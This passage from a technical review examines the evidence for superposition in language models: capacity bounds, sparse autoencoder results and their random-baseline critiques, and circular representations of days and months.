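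For a million features with two active, Vompa's formula gives 306 dimensions for storage, again with an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%. Computing a million outputs would take about 4,500 neurons if the unspecified constant were 1. The number of parameters would then be a tighter limit than the width of the stream. Adler and Shavit describe a network that comes close to their lower bound. It uses on the order of √m log m neurons and makes no errors when at most a fixed number of inputs are active.

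The bound applies to an architecture that has to handle every member of a family of tasks, but a single fixed task can need fewer neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) compute the ANDs of all pairs of m features using on the order of m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 features, there are about 50 million ANDs to output.

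In the basic construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B estimates "A and B". Other active pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the error stays small when there are few active inputs and many neurons.

The logarithmic factors make such results hard to apply at realistic sizes. One of the constructions has a factor of log⁸ m, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features.

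Errors also build up when one computation feeds the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct these errors, which lets a network of width d simulate a circuit of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit get close to d², which *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes to applying a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues respond that the resulting exact readings alone can't explain the gap between the two results, because they also differ in their tasks and in which inputs they cover.

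A neuron's threshold can matter as much as the number of neurons. According to *The Ball and the Box*, if a layer that detects combinations of features could handle m features with a well-chosen bias, it can handle only the fourth root of m with a bias at the midpoint between "on" and "off", so 100 million becomes 100. This is likely because false alarms can come from any of the many inactive features, while misses can come only from the few active ones, so the best threshold is much closer to "on".

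These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The best evidence so far that it can comes from a small network with 50 neurons, trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When the loss was the squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half of the features and ignored the rest. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that it learned all 100 about equally well when the loss was the fourth power of the error. Its loss was then about 26 times lower than the best baseline's without superposition. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features.

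The exponent matters because it changes how heavily the loss penalizes dropping a feature. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 when errors are squared, but four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. Language models train on neither loss, so the experiment doesn't show what they do.

A successful probe for "French and a question" doesn't show that the model computes this combination for any purpose. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout can recover all pairwise ANDs even from suitable random networks, which have learned nothing.

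### Overlap and scaling in real models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect these overlaps to the finding that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They use a version of the toy model of superposition in which some features are more frequent than others. They control the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks the feature vectors, or enlarges them if its sign is reversed.

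With weak superposition, the model stores the most frequent features and drops the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width should lower the loss by only about 13%. With strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlaps between feature directions average about one over the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. The loss followed this pattern for a wide range of frequency distributions, but it fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

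Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row of the unembedding as the feature's direction, and found that the mean squared overlap between directions was roughly inversely proportional to the width. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to the width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduced it by about 47%. They conclude that language models are in strong superposition and that this is an important reason the loss falls with width in this way.

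The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-2 small has 50,257 token directions in 768 dimensions, so they have to overlap. For unit vectors, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 0.00128, and random vectors would average about 1/768, or 0.00130. A measured value near 1/768 shows that the directions are spread out about as evenly as random ones. It doesn't show that a reader could recover several tokens' values at once, and it doesn't cover features that aren't tokens.

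The exponent is more interesting, but wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should depend on depth, and they have to assume that this part falls at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponents aren't enough to identify the mechanism. A stronger test would change only the width, or only the amount of interference, and check whether the loss changes with it.

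### The numbers nobody has

To apply any of these bounds to a trained model, you'd need several quantities that no one has measured independently:

- The number of features, m. A sparse autoencoder gives a count, but the size of its dictionary is a choice. Fortunately, m matters only through its logarithm.
- The number active at once, k, on which the result depends most. Many sparse autoencoders fix this number in advance, so reading it off one of them would be circular.
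- The features' values. The bounds assume a common scale, but the error in a reading depends on the squared values of the other active features. In 768 dimensions, four features with value 1 cause an error of 0.07 in the reading of a fifth. If the fifth has a value of only 0.1, the error nearly drowns it.
- The tolerance, ε. Some later components may need a precise value and others only a rough hint. Halving ε quadruples the number of dimensions in both formulas.
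- The arrangement of the directions and the features that occur together, which decide whether a model does better or worse than random directions would.
- The decoder that the later layers actually amount to.

Until someone measures these, the formulas are most useful for ruling out claims. For example, the first table rules out a three-dimensional channel that carries 100 independent features, with five active at a time and each readable by a dot product along its own random direction. A stream of 4,096 dimensions could plausibly hold millions of features if 20 are active at once. If 200 are active, Vompa's formula no longer guarantees that even the active ones are readable.

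## Recovering features with sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate features, and much of the debate about SAEs is over how many of them are features of the model rather than artifacts of the SAE.

### How the training works

An SAE is a small network with two layers. It trains on stored activations from one place in the language model, whose own weights don't change. From the stream's vector x it computes

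z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The vector z has n numbers, usually many times more than x. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream. The n columns are the entries of the dictionary, and an entry is active when its value in z is above zero.

If the columns have length 1, the classic loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. If the columns' length were not fixed, training could push the penalty towards zero by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns.

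The penalty also distorts the values. For a single entry whose true value is 1, with λ = 0.2, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.9. An entry with a true value below 0.1 becomes zero. Newer designs avoid this by controlling directly which entries are active. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token over a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

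The experimenter mainly chooses the size of the dictionary and the number of active entries (through k or λ). Increasing either usually lowers the reconstruction error, so the experimenter can't identify the right values from the error alone.

Gemma-2-2B has a residual stream of width 2,304, and a typical SAE for it has 73,728 entries, or 32 per dimension. This ratio would establish superposition only if the entries were the model's own features and the encoder read each one accurately.

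### Thirty-four million entries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best-known large case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing the values of such entries changed the model's behavior in ways that matched the entries' descriptions.

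| Entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The number of live features grew more than elevenfold while the residual stream stayed the same. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders can't convert these counts into features per dimension. Templeton and colleagues said that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

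Others soon trained SAEs at a similar scale. Shi and colleagues describe one for GPT-4 with 16 million entries, only 7% of them dead. They also describe Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. According to the Gemma Scope release, 30 million entries would not establish that there are 30 million features. Much of the work since then has tested SAEs, with discouraging results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

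### Sixteen entries for eight features

An SAE can find more entries than dimensions in a model without superposition. Suppose a model stores Olah's coloured shapes in eight dimensions, with one perpendicular direction for each of the four colours and four shapes. Every input has one colour and one shape, each with value 1. A dictionary with eight entries, one for each colour and each shape, rebuilds every activation exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an entry for each of the 16 combinations is also exact, but it uses a single entry at √2 for each input, so the penalty is only 1.41λ.

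The loss therefore favors the 16 entries. Each entry would have an obvious meaning, such as "red square", and someone who took the entries for the model's features would report two features per dimension.

The formal definition of superposition doesn't rule out this mistake. The 16 directions meet both conditions, because they overlap and a threshold can read each combination correctly. The definition assumes a given list of features, which the SAE is supposed to supply.

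Comparing real activations with noise gives somewhat better evidence. Shi and colleagues report a test by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the error scaled with dictionary size to the power −0.26 on GPT-2 small's activations, but to the power −0.04 on Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Leaving aside any error that remains however large the dictionary is, doubling its size would remove about 16% of the error for GPT-2 and 3% for noise. Real activations evidently have structure that extra entries can fit. But coloured shapes have such structure too, since 16 entries fit them better than eight when only one entry can be active.

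### Splitting and random seeds

The effect in the "red square" example also seems to occur in practice. A smaller SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had an entry for San Francisco, while the largest had separate entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general entry such as "starts with the letter a" does not activate on words for which a more specific entry activates instead.

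Absorption depends partly on the training method. Matryoshka SAEs train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, so the general entries can't rely on the specific ones. According to Shi and colleagues, this reduced an absorption score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

Ideally, a feature count should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Shi and colleagues describe a method that comes closer to this by splitting a model's weights, instead of its activations, into rank-one components. In a four-layer language model, the number of live components stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose eightfold, while the number of live units in transcoders (SAE-like networks that imitate an MLP) grew with dictionary size. However, the components are pieces of computation, so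 their number isn't a count of features in the stream.

SAEs also learn different entries when only the random seed differs. The rotation in McCann's models doesn't explain this, because both SAEs are trained on the same activations from the same language model. Two dictionaries can disagree even if all their entries are real features. If a model had 10,000 features and each of two SAEs found 2,000 at random, they would share about 400. Disagreement between seeds therefore shows that at least one dictionary is incomplete or partly arbitrary, but it doesn't show which problem is present.

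### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's success depends on learning. They fixed one part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. In one version the dictionary's directions never moved, in another each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, and in a third the encoder's weights stayed random. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries:

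| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative entry, and guessing would score 0.5. The causal test changes one attribute of a subject, such as the country of a city, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each entry and another predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose directions had stayed near their initial values.

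They conclude that these scores can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The strongest evidence is that the random encoder keeps more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, presumably because almost any concept will match some of its 73,728 random detectors by chance.

The result for directions near a random start is less damaging than it looks, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Training can therefore bring an entry to a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an entry has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a large partial match is still possible. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the explained variance fell to 69% and the editing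 score to 0.68. With fixed directions from the same kind of random start, the figures were 43% and 0.56, so the small learned change in direction seems to account for a good deal of the performance.

The random versions also do not always match the trained SAE. Across three sites and two SAE designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Because each version had only three runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

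Some tests clearly distinguish learned dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues cite work on the indirect-object task in which an SAE with random directions gave much poorer control over the model's answer than a learned one. They also cite a study of models trained on chess games, where the best SAEs scored 0.48 for finding properties of the board, against 0.11 for SAEs trained on an untrained network. Linear probes scored 0.98, so even the best SAEs missed much of the information about the board in the model's activations.

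### When the right answer is known

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs directly on synthetic data, where the true features are known. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 directions active in each, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the three other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

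With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the earlier formula gives an error of about √(20/100) = 0.45 in reading an inactive feature, nearly half the signal. For 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the error is 0.26. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be recovered. Most designs missed features that had been deliberately put in superposition, so a poor result on a language model would not be evidence against superposition in that model.

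### The unexplained part

Even large SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, x − x̂, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error and tested it on new tokens. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 80% to 95% of its variance explained in most middle layers.

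A missing dictionary entry can produce such a pattern. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction v is perpendicular to all the others. The error is then v times the feature's value, which is v·x, so a linear map predicts the error perfectly. A dense component that varies along many directions on nearly every token would have the same effect. The SAE leaves most of it out because representing it would use up the limited number of active entries. Errors that depend on which entries are active, such as mistaking one feature for another, are harder to predict linearly.

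As the dictionary grew with a fixed number of active entries, the part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers. This suggests that larger dictionaries mainly add missing features and barely reduce the rest of the error. For example, if the total error fell from 30% of the variance to 20% while the unpredictable part stayed at 15%, the predictable share of the error would drop from a half to a quarter.

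Engels and colleagues also found that new SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and had less interpretable entries, than SAEs trained on the linear part. A slower search for the best combination of entries reduced the nonlinear part only slightly, so the SAE's simple encoder is probably not its main cause. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active entries, the fitted curve for the unexplained share is 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), where n is the number of dictionary entries. That gives 31% for 16,384 entries, 22% for a million and 20% for 34 million. The floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation and applies to this kind of SAE, so another method might get below it. The floor is higher than the constant nonlinear part of the error, which suggests that some linearly predictable error would remain at any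 dictionary size. A dense component would explain that remaining error.

A dense component can coexist with superposition among the sparse features, though it would interfere with reading them. If it accounted for 19% of the variance, spread evenly over all directions, it would raise the squared interference by about 23%.

Later reports use "dark matter" for other quantities. Shi and colleagues cite one report in which 39% of the weighted paths through a model's computation ran through error terms, and another in which the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts. Neither figure can be compared with a share of variance.

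### The atomic theory

The most optimistic account of SAEs is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also proved the bounds on linear accessibility. They postulate that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M, with no negative weights, and that the directions are spread out enough for the weights to be recovered. They call these features atoms.

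Their uniqueness theorem says that if the inputs cover every combination of K atoms with sufficiently varied values, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active entries. Nor can a different dictionary do so with the same size and the same number of active entries. One with fewer than M entries would need at least 2K active entries on some input. (AI systems proved the final versions of the theorems, and the researchers supply machine-checked proofs.)

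The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, because no input has two colours. A dictionary of the 16 combinations describes each input with one active entry instead of two, which would be impossible if the theorem's condition on the inputs held. The condition is a strong one, because many properties in language exclude or imply each other. Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for simple hierarchies, in which a general feature is active whenever a more specific one is.

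A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold all the atoms. With a suitable number of active entries, they should still recover the most common atoms, and larger ones should recover more. This leads to three predictions:

1. Many entries of a small SAE reappear in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts share entries.
3. Large enough SAEs recover both general features and their specific versions, even if the general ones disappear at intermediate sizes.

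Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. The vectors have 3,072 dimensions in Google's Gemini model and 4,096 in Nvidia's Nemotron model. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger SAEs. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs with 16,384 entries trained on different collections of text. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero. The third prediction held for spelling, geography and biological species, where recovery at every level was best in the two largest SAEs.

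An entry for the prefix "a" shows the predicted disappearance and return. In the smallest SAE, it was active on 88% to 100% of examples from each of four two-letter prefixes. With 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry was active on only 24% to 39% of examples from three of those prefixes, but with 131,072 entries it was active on at least 93% for all four. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active entries.

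### How far this supports superposition

The 70% figure is weaker evidence about superposition than it might seem, because it amounts to fewer persistent directions than each model has dimensions. The Gemini model has about 2,970 persistent directions in 3,072 dimensions, and Nemotron has about 2,840 in 4,096. The comparison between text collections is more relevant, since 26% to 59% of 16,384 is about 4,300 to 9,700 directions, more than either model has dimensions.

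The theory doesn't predict these percentages. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom were proportional to 1/i^1.2, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered would grow as the sixth root of the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096 entries, that is four atoms if the unspecified constant is 1. The simulations recover far more, so the bound is probably loose, but for now the results confirm only the direction of the effect.

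Principal components are also a weak baseline, because components with nearly equal variances are poorly determined and should differ between datasets. A harder comparison would use embeddings from an untrained network to see how much of the stability comes from the texts.

Stable dictionary entries can also be combinations of simpler features. For example, SAEs limited to one active entry per input would learn the same 16 coloured shapes from any large collection of them, with any random seed, even though each one combines a colour and a shape. Stability rules out entries that training produced by accident, but not combinations that every training run learns.

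It is also unknown whether the results hold in the residual stream, and Peng and colleagues name testing this as a next step. Each SAE in such a test should have its own random start. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same start, they have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other, close to the threshold for a match, even if training changed them in unrelated ways.

### What would count against it

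A direct test of superposition would compare a large dictionary with one limited to d perpendicular directions, whose rotation is learned in training. If the perpendicular dictionary reconstructed the stream as well with about as few active entries, there would be little reason to believe in more features than dimensions. The comparison needs to cover a range of active entry counts, because the result can depend on the count. For the coloured shapes, the larger dictionary is better when one entry is active, but the eight perpendicular directions are just as good when two are.

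Nobody seems to have published this test for a language model's residual stream. Shi and colleagues define a "superposition benefit" based on the same kind of comparison, but only for features known in advance. They also report that SAEs detect concepts better than principal components do and are more interpretable. Principal components are perpendicular, but they are chosen for variance, so a rotation chosen for sparse activity might do much better.

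If the number of stable, readable entries levelled off at or below the width, however large the dictionary became, that would also count against superposition. The matches between text collections suggest otherwise, at least for embedding models, but matching directions alone don't show that a reader can recover each value. In language models, a 2023 study of individual neurons found compound words that only a sum of several neurons could pick out, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of superposition. As Shi and colleagues note, the researchers did not try to show that the features outnumbered the neurons.

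## Deciding whether a subspace holds one feature or many

Finding a plane that carries a variable doesn't tell you whether the plane holds one feature or many. The best-studied example is the day of the week. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle in one plane, in calendar order. You could describe the same two dimensions as a single feature whose value is a position on the circle, or as seven features in superposition, one for each day.

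### Seven days in a plane

Place seven unit vectors evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. To read "Monday", take the dot product of the activation with Monday's direction, subtract 0.62 and apply a ReLU:

| Active day | Dot product with Monday's direction | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.38 |
| Tuesday or Sunday | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | −0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday or Friday | −0.90 | 0 |

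Multiplying the reading by 2.66 gives 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day. Seven such readouts, one for each day, recover seven overlapping features from two dimensions, which meets the formal definition of superposition. A linear readout could explain at most a third of each feature's variance.

As with the pentagon, this works only if one feature is active at a time. If Monday and Wednesday are both active, the Tuesday reader returns 0.62 and the readers for the two active days return only 0.15. The strength must also stay near 1, since a Monday at half strength gives 0.5 − 0.62, which the ReLU sets to zero. (A third direction that records the strength would fix this, because the reader could subtract 0.62 times the strength instead.)

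So these seven features can't vary independently. Seven independent on-off features can carry seven bits, but a choice among seven days carries at most 2.8. If every value of a variable counts as a feature, the identity of the current token alone gives GPT-2 small 65 features per dimension. Anyone making a claim about superposition should therefore state whether they are counting variables or their values.

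### A feature that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue for the first description. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

1. The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
2. The parts never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

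A continuous circle meets neither condition. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

Real activations rarely fit such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they fit. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. For the days of the week in GPT-2 small, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475.

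The mixture index does little to distinguish the two descriptions. With the same band width, an evenly filled ring would score 0.22, and seven exact points would score 0.29 because a line can pass through only two of them. Under a strict reading of the definition, seven exact points are reducible, since the two on that line form a lower-dimensional part. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and don't depend on interventions.

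Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE tends to cover a circle with many dictionary entries that point in similar directions. They grouped entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B for days and months. When they ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by the two indices, the three circles, which they had already identified by eye, came 9th, 28th and 15th. They say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable examples.

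We also can't decide the question by counting SAE entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can capture a curved shape either with a few entries that together span it or with many entries that each cover a small region.

Superposition can still occur if we treat the circle as one feature. Engels and colleagues propose that the stream is a sum of low-dimensional features that far outnumber its dimensions, each in its own subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. In GPT-2 small, at most 384 planes can be perpendicular to each other, so the plane of a 385th circle would have to overlap with others.

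### What happens when the circle changes

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly completed only 8 and 10, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

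In Mistral and Llama, researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle that represents days of the week, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's circle did nearly as well as one fitted to the task. It left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. Applied without changes at layer 6, the SAE's circle still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the plane is not an artifact of fitting.

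Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. They conclude from the resulting answers that Mistral encodes the day in the angle and treats the plane as a two-dimensional representation. But seven separate readouts, one for each day, would produce the same pattern. If the model answers with the day whose readout is largest, the plane divides into wedges, as in the Laundry List task, and the answer depends only on the angle.

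### Why the days are in order

Calendar order is harder to explain. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and 12 months in almost 20 million. For independent features, every order causes the same total interference, so the standard toy model doesn't favor calendar order over any other. Some researchers argue that the superposition hypothesis leaves out important structure because it treats the placement of the directions as arbitrary.

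One reply is that researchers were already looking for circles, which they knew from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. That might explain why circles get so much attention, but not why the days are in order. A stronger reply is that correlations between days, and between months, in text determine their positions. This could merely restate the arrangement, since a complete table of dot products between the feature directions fixes it up to a rotation or reflection. The explanation becomes informative if one can predict the arrangement from the text alone.

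*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) does this for word embeddings, which simple models learn from how often words occur near each other. The paper assumes that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. Each row of the co-occurrence table is then a shifted copy of the row above, so the table's principal components are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle, and the faster ones add ripples in further dimensions.

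The prediction closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a language model. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They explain that the use of many other words also depends on the time of year, so those words carry the same pattern. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why representations of celestial objects have a spherical arrangement.

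The ripples mean that the plane holds only part of the arrangement. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in time. By their formula, the first circle can then hold at most about 63% of the variance among the 12 months. The rest lies in up to nine other dimensions. So it helps to check whether the months also differ outside the plane before asking how two dimensions hold all 12.

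### Interference that helps

The theory is also relevant to superposition, because correlated features can share dimensions with less error. Prieto and colleagues studied this with an autoencoder of the same form as the toy model, but with words as features. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The researchers therefore know the true features, which have realistic correlations.

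Interference can help when features occur together. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always do. A network can store both in one dimension, with each word's direction having a length of 0.71. When both words are present, the reading for "Christmas" gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from "December", which adds up to the correct value of 1. If "Christmas" occurs alone, both readings are 0.5, when they should be 1 for "Christmas" and 0 for "December".

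Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. The features overlap, but a linear decoder can still recover them because the data have low rank. In the example, two features contain only one independent number. Weight decay also favors this arrangement because it needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the directions add up to about the number of dimensions instead of the number of features.

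A smaller experiment used 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, even though it had a ReLU. With six to ten dimensions, it used pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

The network trained on Wikipedia text also placed the months in a circle, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. Related words formed clusters, which were clearest when the network had only 200 dimensions or used weight decay.

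In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The two-dimensional circle can hardly account for that accuracy, because which months a text mentions varies in more than two independent ways. The plane shows the months' strongest shared pattern, but the decoder can also use all the other dimensions.

Most of the superposition was nonlinear. At a lenient R² threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most common words from a network with 800 dimensions, and another 4,073 words required the ReLU. The total was 5.7 words per dimension, but there were fewer words in linear superposition than dimensions.

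The network also evidently recovered some words partly by inferring them from the words around them, which is not quite the same as storing them. It recovered "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary passages, but close to zero when each was the only word in the input.

Low rank is also compatible with superposition because a group of features may fill only a few dimensions by varying together in the text. Their directions can still overlap, and less correlated features elsewhere in the stream can still rely on a nonlinear decoder.

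### Subspaces that act as variables

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from features that exclude each other. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. A group of such features can share a subspace with little interference. Features from different groups are often active together, so their subspaces should be perpendicular. Each subspace would then act like a variable, with the features in its group as possible values.

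They tested this on the toy model with 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The trained model placed the two groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces, which works out to four features per dimension.

Their method, neighbor distance minimization, looks for such subspaces without knowing the features. It rotates the activations, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and adjusts the rotation until each activation has a close neighbor within every block. The coloured shapes show why this should work. In the colour subspace, the 16 combinations fall on only four points, so every object has an exact match. In a subspace that mixes two colour coordinates with two shape coordinates, four of the 16 objects have no exact match, and their nearest neighbors are at a distance of 1.

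The method also has to find the size of each block, so it starts with small blocks and merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on information from known circuits in GPT-2 small, such as the previous token and the position of the repeated name. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single one has nearly all the effect:

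| Method | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Groups of SAE entries | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The method's advantage over the SAE groups comes almost entirely from adjusting for the subspaces' size and variance. That adjustment is reasonable, since a large subspace can have a large effect just by containing more of the activation. But Huang and Hahn also chose the method's settings using these same tests, which tilts the comparison in the method's favor.

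An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B used prompts that contradict a known fact, for example by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model used its own knowledge, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it copied the false statement. The results were similar in Gemma-2-2B.

The smallest blocks have 32 dimensions, so this version can't isolate a plane for the days. It also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides some support for that assumption. Small transformers trained on data with several independent factors represented each factor in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, even when they had dimensions to spare. Five independent variables with three values each need only ten dimensions if each variable has its own subspace, but 242 if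 every combination of values has an independent direction.

Huang and Hahn point out that a group of mutually exclusive features can also count as one irreducible feature under Engels and colleagues' definition. For a variable with discrete values, describing the plane as one feature or as several may therefore be equivalent.

### Points between the days

The descriptions differ if the circle is continuous, because a point between Monday and Tuesday should then mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation toward the previous day and "very late" toward the next.

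Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved the layer 2 activation along this curve at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The model was also least sensitive to small changes along seven spokes, one through each day.

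This pattern arises partly because the output vocabulary has seven separate words for the days. It weakened but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday words from the measurement. Moving the activation at layer 28 gave a smoother response, so an experiment close to the output can make the circle look more continuous than it is.

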